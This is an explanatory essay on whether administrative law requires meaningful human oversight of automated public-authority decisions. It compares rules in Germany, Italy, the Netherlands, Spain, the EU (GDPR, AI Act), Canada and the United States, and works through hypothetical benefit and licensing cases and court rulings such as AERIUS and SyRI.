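# Meaningful human oversight of automated administrative decisions: what it requires and whether existing law implies it

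## Automated decisions by public authorities and the question of the missing human

An automated administrative decision is one that a public authority makes about a person or firm wholly or partly by software. Authorities use software to refuse benefits, grant licences, assess taxes and assign teachers to schools. Human oversight means that a person has the power and the practical ability to understand, check, change or stop what the software does. The law often leaves open whether such oversight is required. Legislators wrote most rules of administrative procedure when officials decided every case, so they had no reason to require human involvement. Lawyers now disagree about whether existing law already implies this requirement, whether a legislature has to add it, and whether adding it would do much good.

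### Administrative decisions and their automation

German statute defines an administrative decision as a measure that a public authority takes under public law to regulate an individual case, with immediate legal effect on someone outside the administration. Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer explain this in their German contribution to Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), a set of expert opinions from several legal systems. Refusing a building permit meets the definition. A general regulation does not, because it concerns no individual case, and neither does a letter that merely informs someone, because the measure has to determine rights or duties in a binding way.

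Some of these decisions are bound, meaning that the law fixes the outcome once the authority knows the facts. For example, if a statute grants a fixed payment to every restaurant whose turnover fell by at least a third in a given year, an authority that has the turnover figures has no choice to make. Other decisions are discretionary, either because the law lets the authority weigh considerations and choose between several lawful outcomes, or because it uses a term so open, such as "the public interest", that somebody has to judge what it means in the case at hand.

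Software can follow the steps of a bound decision because the statute contains them. For a discretionary decision, someone has to supply the steps by choosing which factors count and how much weight each one gets. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, describes this choice as discretion that authorities exercise in advance, through the design of the algorithm.

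A decision is fully automated when no person takes part between the application or data and the outcome. In a partly automated decision, software scores, sorts or recommends, and an official issues the result. Partial automation is older and more common. Germany's procedure act of 1976 already covered decisions that an authority issues with the help of automatic equipment, about four decades before the legislature added a provision on fully automated ones. Ferrari Zumbini's *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (2026) compares eleven legal systems and finds that full automation is still relatively uncommon and that authorities use software mainly for data analysis and inspections. *When Is a Decision Automated?*, a fundamental rights analysis, similarly describes systems that assist and inform decision-makers in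 many ways. Lawyers worry that no human is involved, but quite often an official formally signs a decision that a program has already shaped.

The software comes in two broad kinds. A rule-based (or deterministic) program applies conditions that someone wrote down, so an official can later find which condition an applicant failed. A machine-learning program derives patterns from data, and even its makers cannot always list the steps that led from an input to its output.

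### The ordinary duties of a fair procedure

Whatever tools a public authority uses, it owes certain procedural duties to the people it makes decisions about. Lawyers call these duties due process or, in British and Australian law, procedural fairness. The authority must be transparent, which means letting people find out how it decides so that they can check and contest the result. It must give a person a hearing, meaning a chance to present facts and arguments, before it decides against them. It must give reasons for its decision by stating the facts and rules on which the decision is based. The person is also entitled to have a higher authority or a court review the decision and set it aside if it is unlawful.

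This list does not include a human decision-maker. Ferrari Zumbini treats human oversight as a new procedural requirement that emerged only with automation, since traditional procedures either assumed it or overlooked it. The disagreement starts with whether the old duties presuppose an official who understands the case. If they do, an authority that removes the official may breach them even though no text mentions one. Human oversight would then be an implied requirement, a duty that courts or scholars derive from duties stated in texts. If a well-documented program can satisfy the old duties by itself, they do not imply human oversight.

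### A comparison of eleven legal systems

Much of the recent evidence on how legal systems handle the question comes from a comparative study that the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published in 2026. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes its design. The study covers Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, China, the United States and the European Union, which it treats as a separate legal system. It uses the Common Core method from comparative private law, in which researchers give experts from each system the same hypothetical facts and ask how their system would resolve them, taking into account statutes, rulings, scholarship and institutional habits. Two systems with quite different doctrines may reach the same result, which a comparison of statutes alone would miss.

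The questionnaire had six general questions and seven hypothetical cases. The general questions in Ferrari Zumbini, Conticelli and Parona's *Questionnaire* cover, among other things, whether a national act defines automated administrative decisions, whether the constitution or the procedure act contains a general legal basis for them, how far authorities rely on them, and who builds the software. Compulsory human involvement is one item in a longer question about legal requirements, alongside privacy, cybersecurity and access to source code. The experts met in Rome in April 2024, replaced one of the draft cases, added another and adjusted them all so that each could in theory arise in every system. They finished their reports at the end of 2024. Only the Italian and American reports were updated later, in October 2025, so for the other nine systems the study describes the law as it stood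 about two years ago.

Two of the seven cases concern a single applicant. Two more involve large numbers of people, and *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* (della Cananea, 2026) uses them to examine access to source code and the reasonableness of decisions by opaque systems. The remaining three deal with measures that restrict someone's rights. For these, *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026) identifies a general trend towards stronger human oversight and fuller reasons as automation increases.

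In most of the eleven systems, neither the constitution nor the general law of administrative procedure explicitly authorises public authorities to automate their decisions. Ferrari Zumbini counts as exceptions the European Union, with its AI Act, and Italy, which passed a law on artificial intelligence in September 2025. She acknowledges that the AI Act does not expressly concern the exercise of public powers through algorithms, so the European Union is only a partial exception. The lack of a general legal basis does not amount to a ban. British authorities, for instance, may use software to automate decisions unless another rule prevents it, and in several countries statutes for particular sectors authorise some automated decisions.

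She also reports that all eleven systems provide for human oversight, with very different degrees of rigour. These include the Netherlands, where no rule requires a person to be involved and the duty follows, on her account, from the authority's obligation to justify its decisions. They also include the United States, where the federal government cut back human oversight in 2025. The systems agree much less if only written requirements are counted, and lawyers dispute whether unwritten ones should count. The answers to the hypothetical cases also call for caution, since they are experts' predictions of what courts would do, sometimes on points that no court in their system had yet decided.

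### The restaurant bonus and the kiosk licence

In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli analyses the two cases about single applicants. In the first, a government offers money to restaurant owners who suffered heavy losses during the COVID pandemic. Mrs Ratatouille believes that she meets all the requirements for a €5,000 bonus and fills in every field of the online application. The platform then blocks the application and displays a message that she is not eligible, without giving a reason or identifying the requirement she failed. She cannot correct the application, withdraw it or submit a new one. When she asks the responsible office for an explanation, staff tell her that the blocking amounts to a formal refusal. Nobody hears her case before or after the refusal.

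Conticelli reads Mrs Ratatouille's hypothetical case as a fully automated decision by a rule-based program with little or no discretion. That is the natural reading, though the hypothetical does not specify what kind of algorithm the platform used or how precise the eligibility rules were. Limited public funds could also complicate the case if meeting the criteria did not guarantee payment. On the stated facts, however, Mrs Ratatouille cannot tell whether she failed to meet a requirement or typed a figure wrongly.

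The message might not even count as a decision, because one could treat it as mere information, which nobody can appeal against. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer conclude in *Case 1* that a German court would treat it as a decision, since the office's reply shows that it will not issue any other. The Dutch contributors, Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink, describe a real case in which a man applied for COVID support in 2020 through a digital form. Unlike in Mrs Ratatouille's case, an on-screen message gave a reason, which was that his housing costs were too low, but he could not complete the form. The authority argued that his screenshot was not a decision and that he therefore could not object to it. The District Court of Amsterdam disagreed in May 2022.

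In the second case, Ms Tramp applies to a local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps at a kiosk. The authority uses an AI program that evaluates the area's population density, traffic, and social and economic conditions, together with the applicant's personal, economic and professional circumstances. The program produces a negative opinion. The authority refuses the licence, referring to that opinion and adding only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. Ms Tramp asks for access to the program to understand its logic, and the authority refuses this too. She challenges both refusals in court. The experts had to consider, among other things, whether the authority could at that stage supply reasons written by a person, described in Zußner and Wang's *Case 2* (2026) as "posthumous" reasons.

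The decision in Ms Tramp's case is partly automated and, as most of the experts read it, discretionary. The program only advises the authority, which makes the decision. Yet nothing in the refusal suggests that an official assessed the case independently, and Conticelli infers that the program's opinion must have counted so heavily that no alternative remained. Unlike Mrs Ratatouille's case, which involves no official until she complains, Ms Tramp's involves one throughout, but that official may not have had a decisive role. A role is decisive if it could have changed the outcome and the official had the information, authority and time needed to perform it.

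### When a person can step in, and what for

Ferrari Zumbini distinguishes three models of supervision by when a person oversees the system, and authorities may combine them. Before the system is used, people design, test and approve the algorithm. While it runs, they monitor it and can intervene. After it produces an output, but before the authority issues its decision, someone reviews the output and settles what the authority will do. She calls this last model "ex-post" supervision, which can mislead because the review still comes before the decision. It differs from an appeal against a decision that has already taken effect.

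In the bonus case, testers could have noticed before launch that the platform blocks people without showing which requirement they have not met. Staff monitoring the running system might have noticed an unusual number of blocked applications from one type of restaurant. Only a check before the refusal went out would have ensured that a person looked at Mrs Ratatouille's own application. Such checks also take the most work, because the work grows with every application, whereas a test before launch covers them all.

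Which moment matters most depends on the purpose of human involvement. The most obvious purpose is to correct errors, such as a mistyped figure or a faulty rule. A second is to fit the decision to the circumstances of the person affected. Conticelli argues that automation must not replace the human capacity to weigh factors specific to the context, especially where proportionality, equality and fairness are at stake. Ms Tramp, for example, might have raised something about her street that the program's variables did not capture. Oversight can also help explain the decision, because an official who understands the output can tell the applicant what it is based on. It can also fix responsibility, so that an identifiable official or body answers for the result.

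Respect for dignity is a different kind of purpose, because the objection is to a machine deciding about a human being at all, even when it decides correctly. A sentence in the constitution of the German state of Bremen comes close to this idea: "Man is superior to technology and machines." Ferrari Zumbini reads it somewhat more narrowly, as a sign of deep-seated distrust of machines that decide without human supervision and accountability.

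An arrangement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Austrian law generally requires an authorised person to sign written decisions, which establishes who is responsible even if that person has corrected nothing. Thorough testing before launch could well remove more errors than officials reading files one by one, but Ms Tramp would still not know why she lost. A bound decision leaves little room to fit the outcome to the person, but it can still be wrong. Better software would not satisfy someone who objects to automated decisions on grounds of dignity.

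There are four views on how the law should treat human oversight of automated decisions. The first is that legislatures have to write it into law, because general duties do not reliably secure it. The second is that existing law already implies it, since an authority can hardly explain its decisions and answer for them unless some person understands how they were made. The third is that other safeguards, such as good records, open source code or an effective appeal, can serve the same purpose without a person in every decision. The fourth and most sceptical view is that officials cannot provide the oversight such rules are meant to secure, partly because people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

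## The view that human oversight must be written into law

Suppose Ms Tramp wants to argue that an official should have examined her kiosk application and that nobody did. Her lawyer can cite a statute if one requires this. Otherwise, the lawyer has to persuade a court that an older duty, such as the duty to give reasons, implies this unwritten requirement, and the authority will reply that it followed every written rule. People who hold the first view can accept that Ms Tramp might win this argument, but they think her protection should not depend on winning it.

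### What an express rule can achieve

With an express rule, an authority knows before it buys any software which decisions need an official and what that official has to do. Applicants know what they can ask for, and a court has a standard to apply and, if the drafters were careful, a consequence for breach. French law has an express rule of this kind for a different safeguard, the duty to state in a decision that an algorithm contributed to it. According to the French answer in Zußner and Wang, since July 2020 a decision without that statement has been void, so Mrs Ratatouille could have her refusal annulled on this ground alone.

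Writing human oversight into law does not guarantee it in practice. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people reject decisions made by software alone, and it formally covers public authorities too. Yet Ferrari Zumbini reports that no citizen there has taken the government to court over an automated administrative decision.

Another argument is that the legislature should decide how far to automate. The choice involves speed, cost and the protection of a great many people at once, whereas a judge sees a single case, often long after the authority has installed the system. Germany's legislature reserved the choice for itself in 2017. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, one purpose given in a parliamentary report was that the legislator alone, not the administration, should identify the procedures suitable for full automation. In Italy, Galetta and Pinotti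 (2023) drew a similar line. They accepted the general law on administrative procedure, which directs authorities to work with automated tools, as a sufficient basis for organising an authority's internal work, but not for automating the final decision in an individual case.

The most far-reaching argument for a rule concerns discretionary decisions. In 2019 the Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé defended a "reserve of humanity" (*reserva de humanidad*), under which only a person could exercise discretion. The name copies the "reserve of law", a constitutional doctrine under which only a statute may regulate certain matters. Legislatures grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and they expect the authority to weigh the circumstances with care. A program weighs the factors that someone gave it or that it found in past data. It has no empathy with the applicant,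 and it may miss a circumstance nobody foresaw. On this argument, an authority that leaves the choice to a program has not really exercised its discretion. Ferrari Zumbini cites Ponce Solé for the constitutional version of the argument, that an automated measure may be arbitrary if it prevents the authority from considering factors a person would have evaluated.

The Spanish region of Aragon has enacted something close to this. Its Law 5/2021 prohibits automated administrative acts wherever the decision depends on subjective criteria. Spain's national Law 40/2015 is less strict. It defines an automated act as one with no direct involvement by a civil servant, and it requires the authority to name in advance the body that will program, supervise and, where appropriate, audit the system. It therefore requires oversight of the system but not of each decision. Some scholars would confine automated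 acts to bound decisions, in which the law leaves the authority no discretion, although the law's definition contains no such limit.

The reserve of humanity would help Ms Tramp much more than Mrs Ratatouille, because the decision about Mrs Ratatouille's bonus probably involved no discretion. The argument also relies partly on what programs cannot do, and that part has weakened. A current language model can take account of an unusual circumstance that an applicant describes in a letter, which the administrative software of 2019 mostly could not. The argument now rests mainly on the claim that the choice belongs to someone who can answer for it, however well the software would choose.

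### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known explicit rule in Europe is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which applies to both companies and public authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the rule is worded as a right but works as a general prohibition, so an applicant does not have to invoke it first.

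An organisation may make a solely automated decision under three exceptions: if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, Article 22(3) requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It does not mention decisions authorised by law, the exception that public authorities mostly need. For those decisions, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" but does not specify that these must include human intervention. Levitina describes the right to human intervention as applying wherever automation is permitted, which goes further than the wording. The regulation's preamble supports her reading, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is.

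European data protection authorities have tried to prevent token compliance. Under their guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers more than the machine's output. Courts have since had to decide how much influence software can have before a decision counts as "solely" automated.

Even on a generous reading, Article 22 leaves out a good deal:

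- It protects natural persons and their data. A company that applies for a licence, or disputes its own tax assessment, generally cannot rely on it.
- It does not cover partly automated decisions. Levitina points out that an organisation which classifies its process as human-made may also conclude that it need not tell people about the automation. They then have little chance of discovering that the classification was wrong.
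- National law can remove the prohibition. Article 40 of the Dutch GDPR Implementation Act lifts it for automated decisions that are necessary to comply with a legal obligation or to carry out a task in the public interest, provided that they do not rest on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics).

The Dutch exemption covers much of what public authorities do, but it still requires suitable measures to protect the person. Under Article 40, organisations that are not administrative authorities meet this requirement if they provide human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the decision. The article contains no such list for administrative authorities, so it is less specific about a benefits office than about a private body.

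The basic prohibition would protect Mrs Ratatouille fairly well. The European Union's answer to the bonus case in Zußner and Wang assumes that the European Commission ran the scheme and applies the parallel rule that binds EU institutions. Under that rule, the refusal would be unlawful because she had not consented and the hypothetical mentions no law authorising an automated refusal. Article 22 leads to the same result for a national authority, but a legislature could reverse it by authorising the platform and adding some safeguards.

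The Commission has also proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Public authorities would gain little from this second change, since they seldom rely on contracts, and the exception for decisions authorised by law would remain.

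### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 specifies in much more detail what the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers, the firms or bodies that develop a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, which include the public authorities that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, conclude that oversight under these rules has to be more than formal or symbolic.

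Neither article, however, requires a person to make or approve every decision. Article 14 comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For a benefits system, an authority could arguably comply by having a trained team watch the running system and intervene when something looks wrong, even if nobody read a given applicant's file.

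The larger limit is which systems count as high-risk. The Act lists particular uses, including decisions on essential public benefits, education, law enforcement and migration, so Ferrari Zumbini's statement that it classifies AI systems used by public administrations as high-risk is too broad. The European Union's answers in the same comparative study treat neither the bonus platform nor the kiosk program as high-risk. This is open to dispute for the bonus, since a payment that supports someone's livelihood in a pandemic might count as an essential benefit, but a kiosk licence does not seem to fit any of the listed uses.

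Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that a listed system can escape the high-risk rules if its actual use carries little risk, but an unlisted system does not come under them however severely it affects people. The Act's preamble also excludes software that merely executes rules written by people from the definition of an AI system. If the bonus platform is a simple rule-based program, as seems likely, the high-risk rules do not apply to it, whether or not it is listed.

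The date from which the high-risk duties apply may also have changed. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to these listed uses from 2 August 2026, and it gave systems that public authorities already had in use until August 2030. On 19 November 2025, as Ferrari Zumbini notes, the Commission proposed targeted changes to the Act. Under that proposal, the duties for the listed uses would start once the Commission had confirmed that technical standards were available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. An official or applicant who wants to rely on Article 14 now would therefore need to check whether, and in what form, the postponement became law.

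### Germany's rule on fully automated decisions

Under § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room for judgement that courts review only to a limited extent). The rule comes close to a reserve of humanity, though the legislature limited automation for practical reasons. It did not trust software to weigh competing considerations or interpret ambiguous legal terms.

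Whether a decision is bound or discretionary does not always determine whether an algorithm can make it. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain, a term such as "prevailing public interest" can be open to full judicial review, so that the decision counts as bound, and still require an assessment that an algorithm cannot make. Some scholars would exclude such decisions from full automation as well, but the legislative history does not support them. Conversely, where only one lawful choice remains in practice, full automation may be acceptable even though the statute grants discretion.

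Since 2017, a second provision, § 24(1), has required an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider facts that a party supplies, that matter in the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not pick up. For example, a restaurant owner might write that her turnover looked normal only because an insurer had paid a claim that month. If the form has no field for this, somebody will usually have to read her letter. The duty covers only facts that can affect the outcome, and the general procedure act does not specify how a party should bring them to an official's attention.

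German tax law is more precise. The tax office may assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name three such reasons: the risk management system flags the return, staff select it in a random check, or the taxpayer requests an official's review in a special section of the form. This is perhaps the clearest model of an express rule, because it allows most returns to be assessed automatically and still gives each taxpayer a way to reach a person. In 2022, Bavaria dropped the exclusion of discretionary decisions from automation, but its authorities must regularly check their algorithms and offer advice and hearings in non-digital form.

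The two hypothetical cases show what difference § 35a would make. Under the German answer in Zußner and Wang, the bonus decision may be fully automated if eligibility depends only on facts that anyone can determine objectively. The answer does not address § 35a's other condition, that a legal provision must permit the automation, and the hypothetical mentions no such provision. This omission may not matter much to Mrs Ratatouille, because the court will award her the bonus directly if she meets the criteria and will otherwise uphold the refusal, even if it is formally defective. A breach of § 35a would therefore not change the outcome of a bound decision, though she would have to go to court to find out whether she was eligible.

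Under German law, as Zußner and Wang describe it, the refusal of the kiosk licence was unlawful. The program weighed several factors and so used discretion that only people may exercise. The authority cannot correct this error afterwards, and the court cannot disregard it, because it may have influenced the result. This is a strong remedy, but Ms Tramp would receive the licence only if the law entitled her to it.

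But the answer assumes that the decision was fully automated. On the stated facts, the program gave an opinion and the authority then refused the licence. § 35a does not mention decisions in which an official takes part, and German law places few restrictions on software that only assists. An authority could argue that § 35a does not apply because an official issued the refusal. To reject that argument, a court would have to examine what the official did beyond filling a formal role, and the statute contains no test for this. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer themselves note that it is difficult to distinguish partial from full automation.

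### Italy's law of 2025

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 closes this gap, at least on paper, because it applies whether or not a decision is fully automated. Under Article 14, public administrations must use artificial intelligence to work faster and better, while ensuring that people know how it works and that its use is traceable. The article's second paragraph requires AI to be "instrumental and supportive" and authorities to respect the autonomy and decision-making power of a person, who alone answers for the result. The third paragraph requires administrations to take technical, organisational and training measures. Article 3 adds a general principle that human oversight and intervention must be ensured, as Galetta and D'Ancona explain in *Italy*.

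Ferrari Zumbini infers from Article 14 that an official should review every algorithmic output before it becomes final and must be free to override it. This reading is reasonable, since an official's power to decide is hardly respected if the official has no chance to use it, but the article does not state it expressly. Nor does the article specify what the official must look at, how an applicant could prove that no real review took place, or what happens to a decision that breaches it. An earlier rule for public procurement, Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code, is somewhat more concrete, as it requires a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision.

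The Italian answers to the two cases rely on earlier court rulings and do not apply Article 14, so its effect has to be worked out from the wording. If the bonus platform used AI, the refusal was plainly unlawful, because the software replaced a human decision instead of supporting one. If the platform was an ordinary rule-based program, Article 14 may not apply, since the law uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Mrs Ratatouille would then have to rely on the principles that Italian courts developed before the statute. Ms Tramp's program certainly counts as AI. The authority will say that it only supported an official, and she will answer that a refusal which merely refers to the program's opinion shows no autonomous judgement. Her argument is good, and better than it would be under § 35a, but a court would still have to decide how much independent thought the article requires.

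### Canada's directive and the American memoranda

Canada avoids several of these gaps by making the human role depend on what is at stake. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it. Before using a system, a department completes an assessment that places the system at one of four levels. At the first two levels, the effects on people are minor or moderate and probably reversible, and the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the third and fourth, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include defined points at which people intervene.

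A one-off bonus would probably fall into a lower level, so no official would have to look at Mrs Ratatouille's application. A licence that someone's livelihood depends on might well rank higher. The directive would not help Ms Tramp, though, because it does not apply to local authorities. It is also an internal policy, not a statute, and each department assesses its own systems.

The United States has also relied on instructions to federal agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs how agencies operate, issued a memorandum on AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to train the people operating these systems and provide additional human oversight for significant decisions. When AI affected people's rights, agencies also had to notify anyone who received an adverse decision, offer human consideration and a remedy, and let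 people opt out of the automated process where practicable. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with a new one.

Ferrari Zumbini reports that the 2025 framework reduced human oversight in the name of efficiency. The new memorandum only partly supports this, because it keeps the written requirement of oversight. Human oversight, intervention and accountability remain among the minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The memorandum also keeps the training requirement and directs agencies to give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It mainly removed the surrounding protections, above all the opt-out and the duty to notify the individual. These losses matter because someone who does not know that AI was involved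 is unlikely to ask for human review.

The 2025 memorandum is broader than the GDPR in one respect, since a system can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules by having someone sign off on each decision. But both American texts allow waivers, and the first was replaced after about a year, which shows how much less permanent such instructions are than a statute.

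### Whether a written rule excludes an unwritten one

The spread of partial rules makes the first view harder to defend, because lawyers often infer that a text which mentions one thing excludes others. If the AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, an authority could argue that other systems need none. If § 35a bars full automation of discretionary decisions, bound decisions can presumably be made without a person. The same argument can be made from two articles of Italy's Law 132. Article 15 "always" reserves decisions on law, facts and evidence in court to the judge, whereas Article 14 uses softer language about administrators. One might conclude that the legislature deliberately gave officials a weaker role.

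The strength of this argument depends on whether the legislature meant to settle the whole question. § 35a is part of the general law of administrative procedure and deals with exactly this issue, so it is fair to infer that German law does not require an official to take part in a bound decision whose automation a legal provision has permitted, although there is a separate duty to consider facts that the software cannot read. The inference is much weaker for the GDPR, which regulates personal data, and the AI Act, which mainly regulates product safety, because neither purports to list everything that a fair administrative procedure requires. According to the AI Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation.

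Courts and scholars have also done the opposite, treating an express rule as evidence of a wider principle. Galetta and D'Ancona read Articles 14 and 15 of the Italian law as expressions of the same idea, which courts had already recognised, and they report that scholars would apply the procurement rule to automated administrative action generally. The EU's Court of Justice also went beyond the written rules in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the automated analysis of communications data. It held that before an authority takes a measure against a person, someone must re-examine the result individually by non-automated means. The privacy directive it was interpreting contains no such requirement, and the court did not treat Article 22 of the GDPR as exhaustive. The European Union's answer to the bonus case in Zußner and Wang relies on this ruling.

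Still, an authority just outside the scope of a written rule has an argument it would not have had without the rule. A legislature that adopts a rule for some decisions can address this by adding one sentence saying that the rule does not change the duties under general administrative law.

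## The view that the duty to explain already implies human oversight

No written rule on human oversight covers every decision, and an authority making a decision that isn't covered will say that it has no duty to the applicant to involve an official. Supporters of the second view answer that the authority must still explain the decision to the applicant, and that it cannot do so without officials who understand the software.

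### The derivation

The most compact version comes from Ferrari Zumbini, in her account of Dutch law. The authority must be able to reconstruct and justify the path that led to an automated outcome, and in her view this "necessarily presupposes substantial human control". Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The authority must give the person concerned intelligible reasons for its decision.
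2. It can give such reasons only if it can reconstruct how the outcome arose.
3. It can reconstruct the outcome only if it has officials who understand and control the system.
4. It must therefore have such officials, although no text says so.

The conclusion follows from the premises if a duty to achieve something includes a duty to do whatever is indispensable for it, which few lawyers would dispute. The premises are of different kinds. Whether an authority must give reasons is a question of law, and one can look up the answer for each country. The claim that giving reasons requires reconstruction is close to a logical truth, but only if "reasons" means the grounds that actually produced the decision. If any sound justification would do, the authority could write one without knowing how the software had arrived at the outcome. The claim that reconstruction requires officials is a factual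 one about software and organisations, so it could be true of one program and false of another, and could stop being true as software improves.

The premise that authorities have a legal duty to explain their decisions is fairly secure, though more so in some legal systems than in others. De Bellis compares how the eleven systems would treat a tax notice that a data-mining program generates, demanding extra tax and a penalty for fraud. The notice gives no reason beyond the use of the algorithm, although the taxpayer's income and tax were the same as the year before. In Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a court would probably annul it for lack of reasons. In Germany and Estonia, the notice would fail because the authority had not proved its case. The argument that a duty to explain implies human oversight has less support where a court asks whether the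 tax was due, and not why the authority thought so. British law also has no general duty to give reasons, though judges have developed one out of fairness for particular situations. American courts reach similar results through the rule that agencies may not act arbitrarily.

### The Dutch AERIUS judgments

A division of the Dutch Raad van State (Council of State) is the country's highest general administrative court. Its leading ruling on automation, *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), concerned permits for farms near protected nature areas. Nitrogen from farms damages some of these habitats, so a national programme set how much more nitrogen each area could receive. Authorities applied the programme using software called AERIUS. A user enters the planned sources of emissions, such as a larger cattle shed, and AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen will land on each protected area, whether the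 farm needs a permit and whether the area's limit leaves room for the added nitrogen. The software and 190 factsheets about its data and methods were publicly available online.

This was more openness than most authorities offer, but the court still found it insufficient. As Benhadi (2019) explains in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, the court reasoned that someone who wants to challenge a partly automated decision but cannot see the choices, data and assumptions behind it faces a "black box" and enters the lawsuit at a disadvantage. To prevent this, the responsible ministers had to publish those choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Publication had to allow opponents to have them assessed and to dispute them with arguments, and allow the court to review the permits on that basis.

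The court then listed the gaps. AERIUS showed how far nitrogen levels would fall but not why. Its forecast assumed that a certain percentage of farms would close, and nobody had explained where the percentage came from. The calculations behind the programme's permit exemption for very small deposits were missing. Benhadi traces the underlying rule to earlier rulings about noise. In one, from 2015, a minister had argued that opponents of a ring road in Groningen could send an expert to look at the model's data by appointment. The court replied that the minister should have supplied the data unasked, and found the decision carelessly prepared.

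In July 2018 the court refined the rule to make it workable for authorities. According to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), the duty to publish applies above all to data that a user enters for the particular decision. The decision must at least make clear which choices the authority made about these data. The authority does not have to publish the complete standard dataset with each decision, but it must provide standard data that a party needs for an appeal. Verboeket and van den Brink base these requirements on the duty to give reasons and the duty of care in preparing decisions, and they also cite a Supreme Court judgment of August 2018 for the duty of disclosure. The advisory division of the Raad van State (2018) recommended that the duties to give reasons and to take care become stricter as government digitises, so that a decision would have to state which algorithmic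 rules the authority used and which data it took from other bodies.

AERIUS is strong authority for the link between giving reasons and being able to reconstruct a decision, but much weaker authority for the need for officials. The court's remedy was publication, and it was the opponents, their experts and the judge who had to be able to understand the software. Nobody won on the ground that an official had failed to consider a particular permit. Ferrari Zumbini's inference is still reasonable up to a point, because a ministry can explain why it assumed a certain rate of farm closures only if someone there knows the reason. But that person may have made the choice years before the farmer applied, and need never see the application.

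The Dutch lawyers de Poorter and Goossens draw a different conclusion from the spread of algorithms. They argue in *Effectieve rechtsbescherming bij algoritmische besluitvorming in het bestuursrecht* that, because human intervention by the administration is declining, effective protection depends on closer judicial review of the substance of decisions. The Dutch legislature has not relied on the inference from explanation to human oversight. Its act on partnerships that pool data, for instance to fight organised crime, expressly requires a person to assess whether a result of automated analysis was produced carefully. A separate provision, which Verboeket and van den Brink also describe, prohibits algorithms whose outcomes nobody can trace and verify. The act would hardly have needed both provisions if traceable software already implied human assessment, although legislatures sometimes write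 down what courts would have held anyway.

### SyRI

The other well-known Dutch ruling is about a system that people did operate. The System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let authorities combine data on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued the state. The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people might otherwise adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check what kind of system SyRI was, and people it flagged could not defend themselves against a suspicion they often knew nothing about.

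Analysts at a government inspectorate examined SyRI's matches before they issued a risk report, and another authority would then decide whether to investigate, so SyRI did not stop anyone's benefit by itself. The court ruled against the legislation without deciding whether this process counted as automated decision-making under the GDPR. The analysts may have understood the model well, but people outside the system had no explanation of it, and more or better officials would not have provided one while the model stayed secret. The ruling therefore shows that human involvement does not satisfy a duty of transparency. The court did not need to decide whether that duty requires human involvement.

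### The Italian judgments of 2019

In 2015 an Italian school reform launched an extraordinary national recruitment plan, and the education ministry let an algorithm assign teachers to posts. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces and complained that lower-ranked colleagues had received the posts they wanted, but nobody could tell them why. The Regional Administrative Court of Lazio adopted the strongest form of the view that the duty to explain implies human oversight. Galetta and D'Ancona report its position that an algorithm, even one whose rules people have fixed in advance, can never provide the guarantees of the general law on administrative procedure. On that reasoning, a procedure without officials is unlawful however well the authority documents it.

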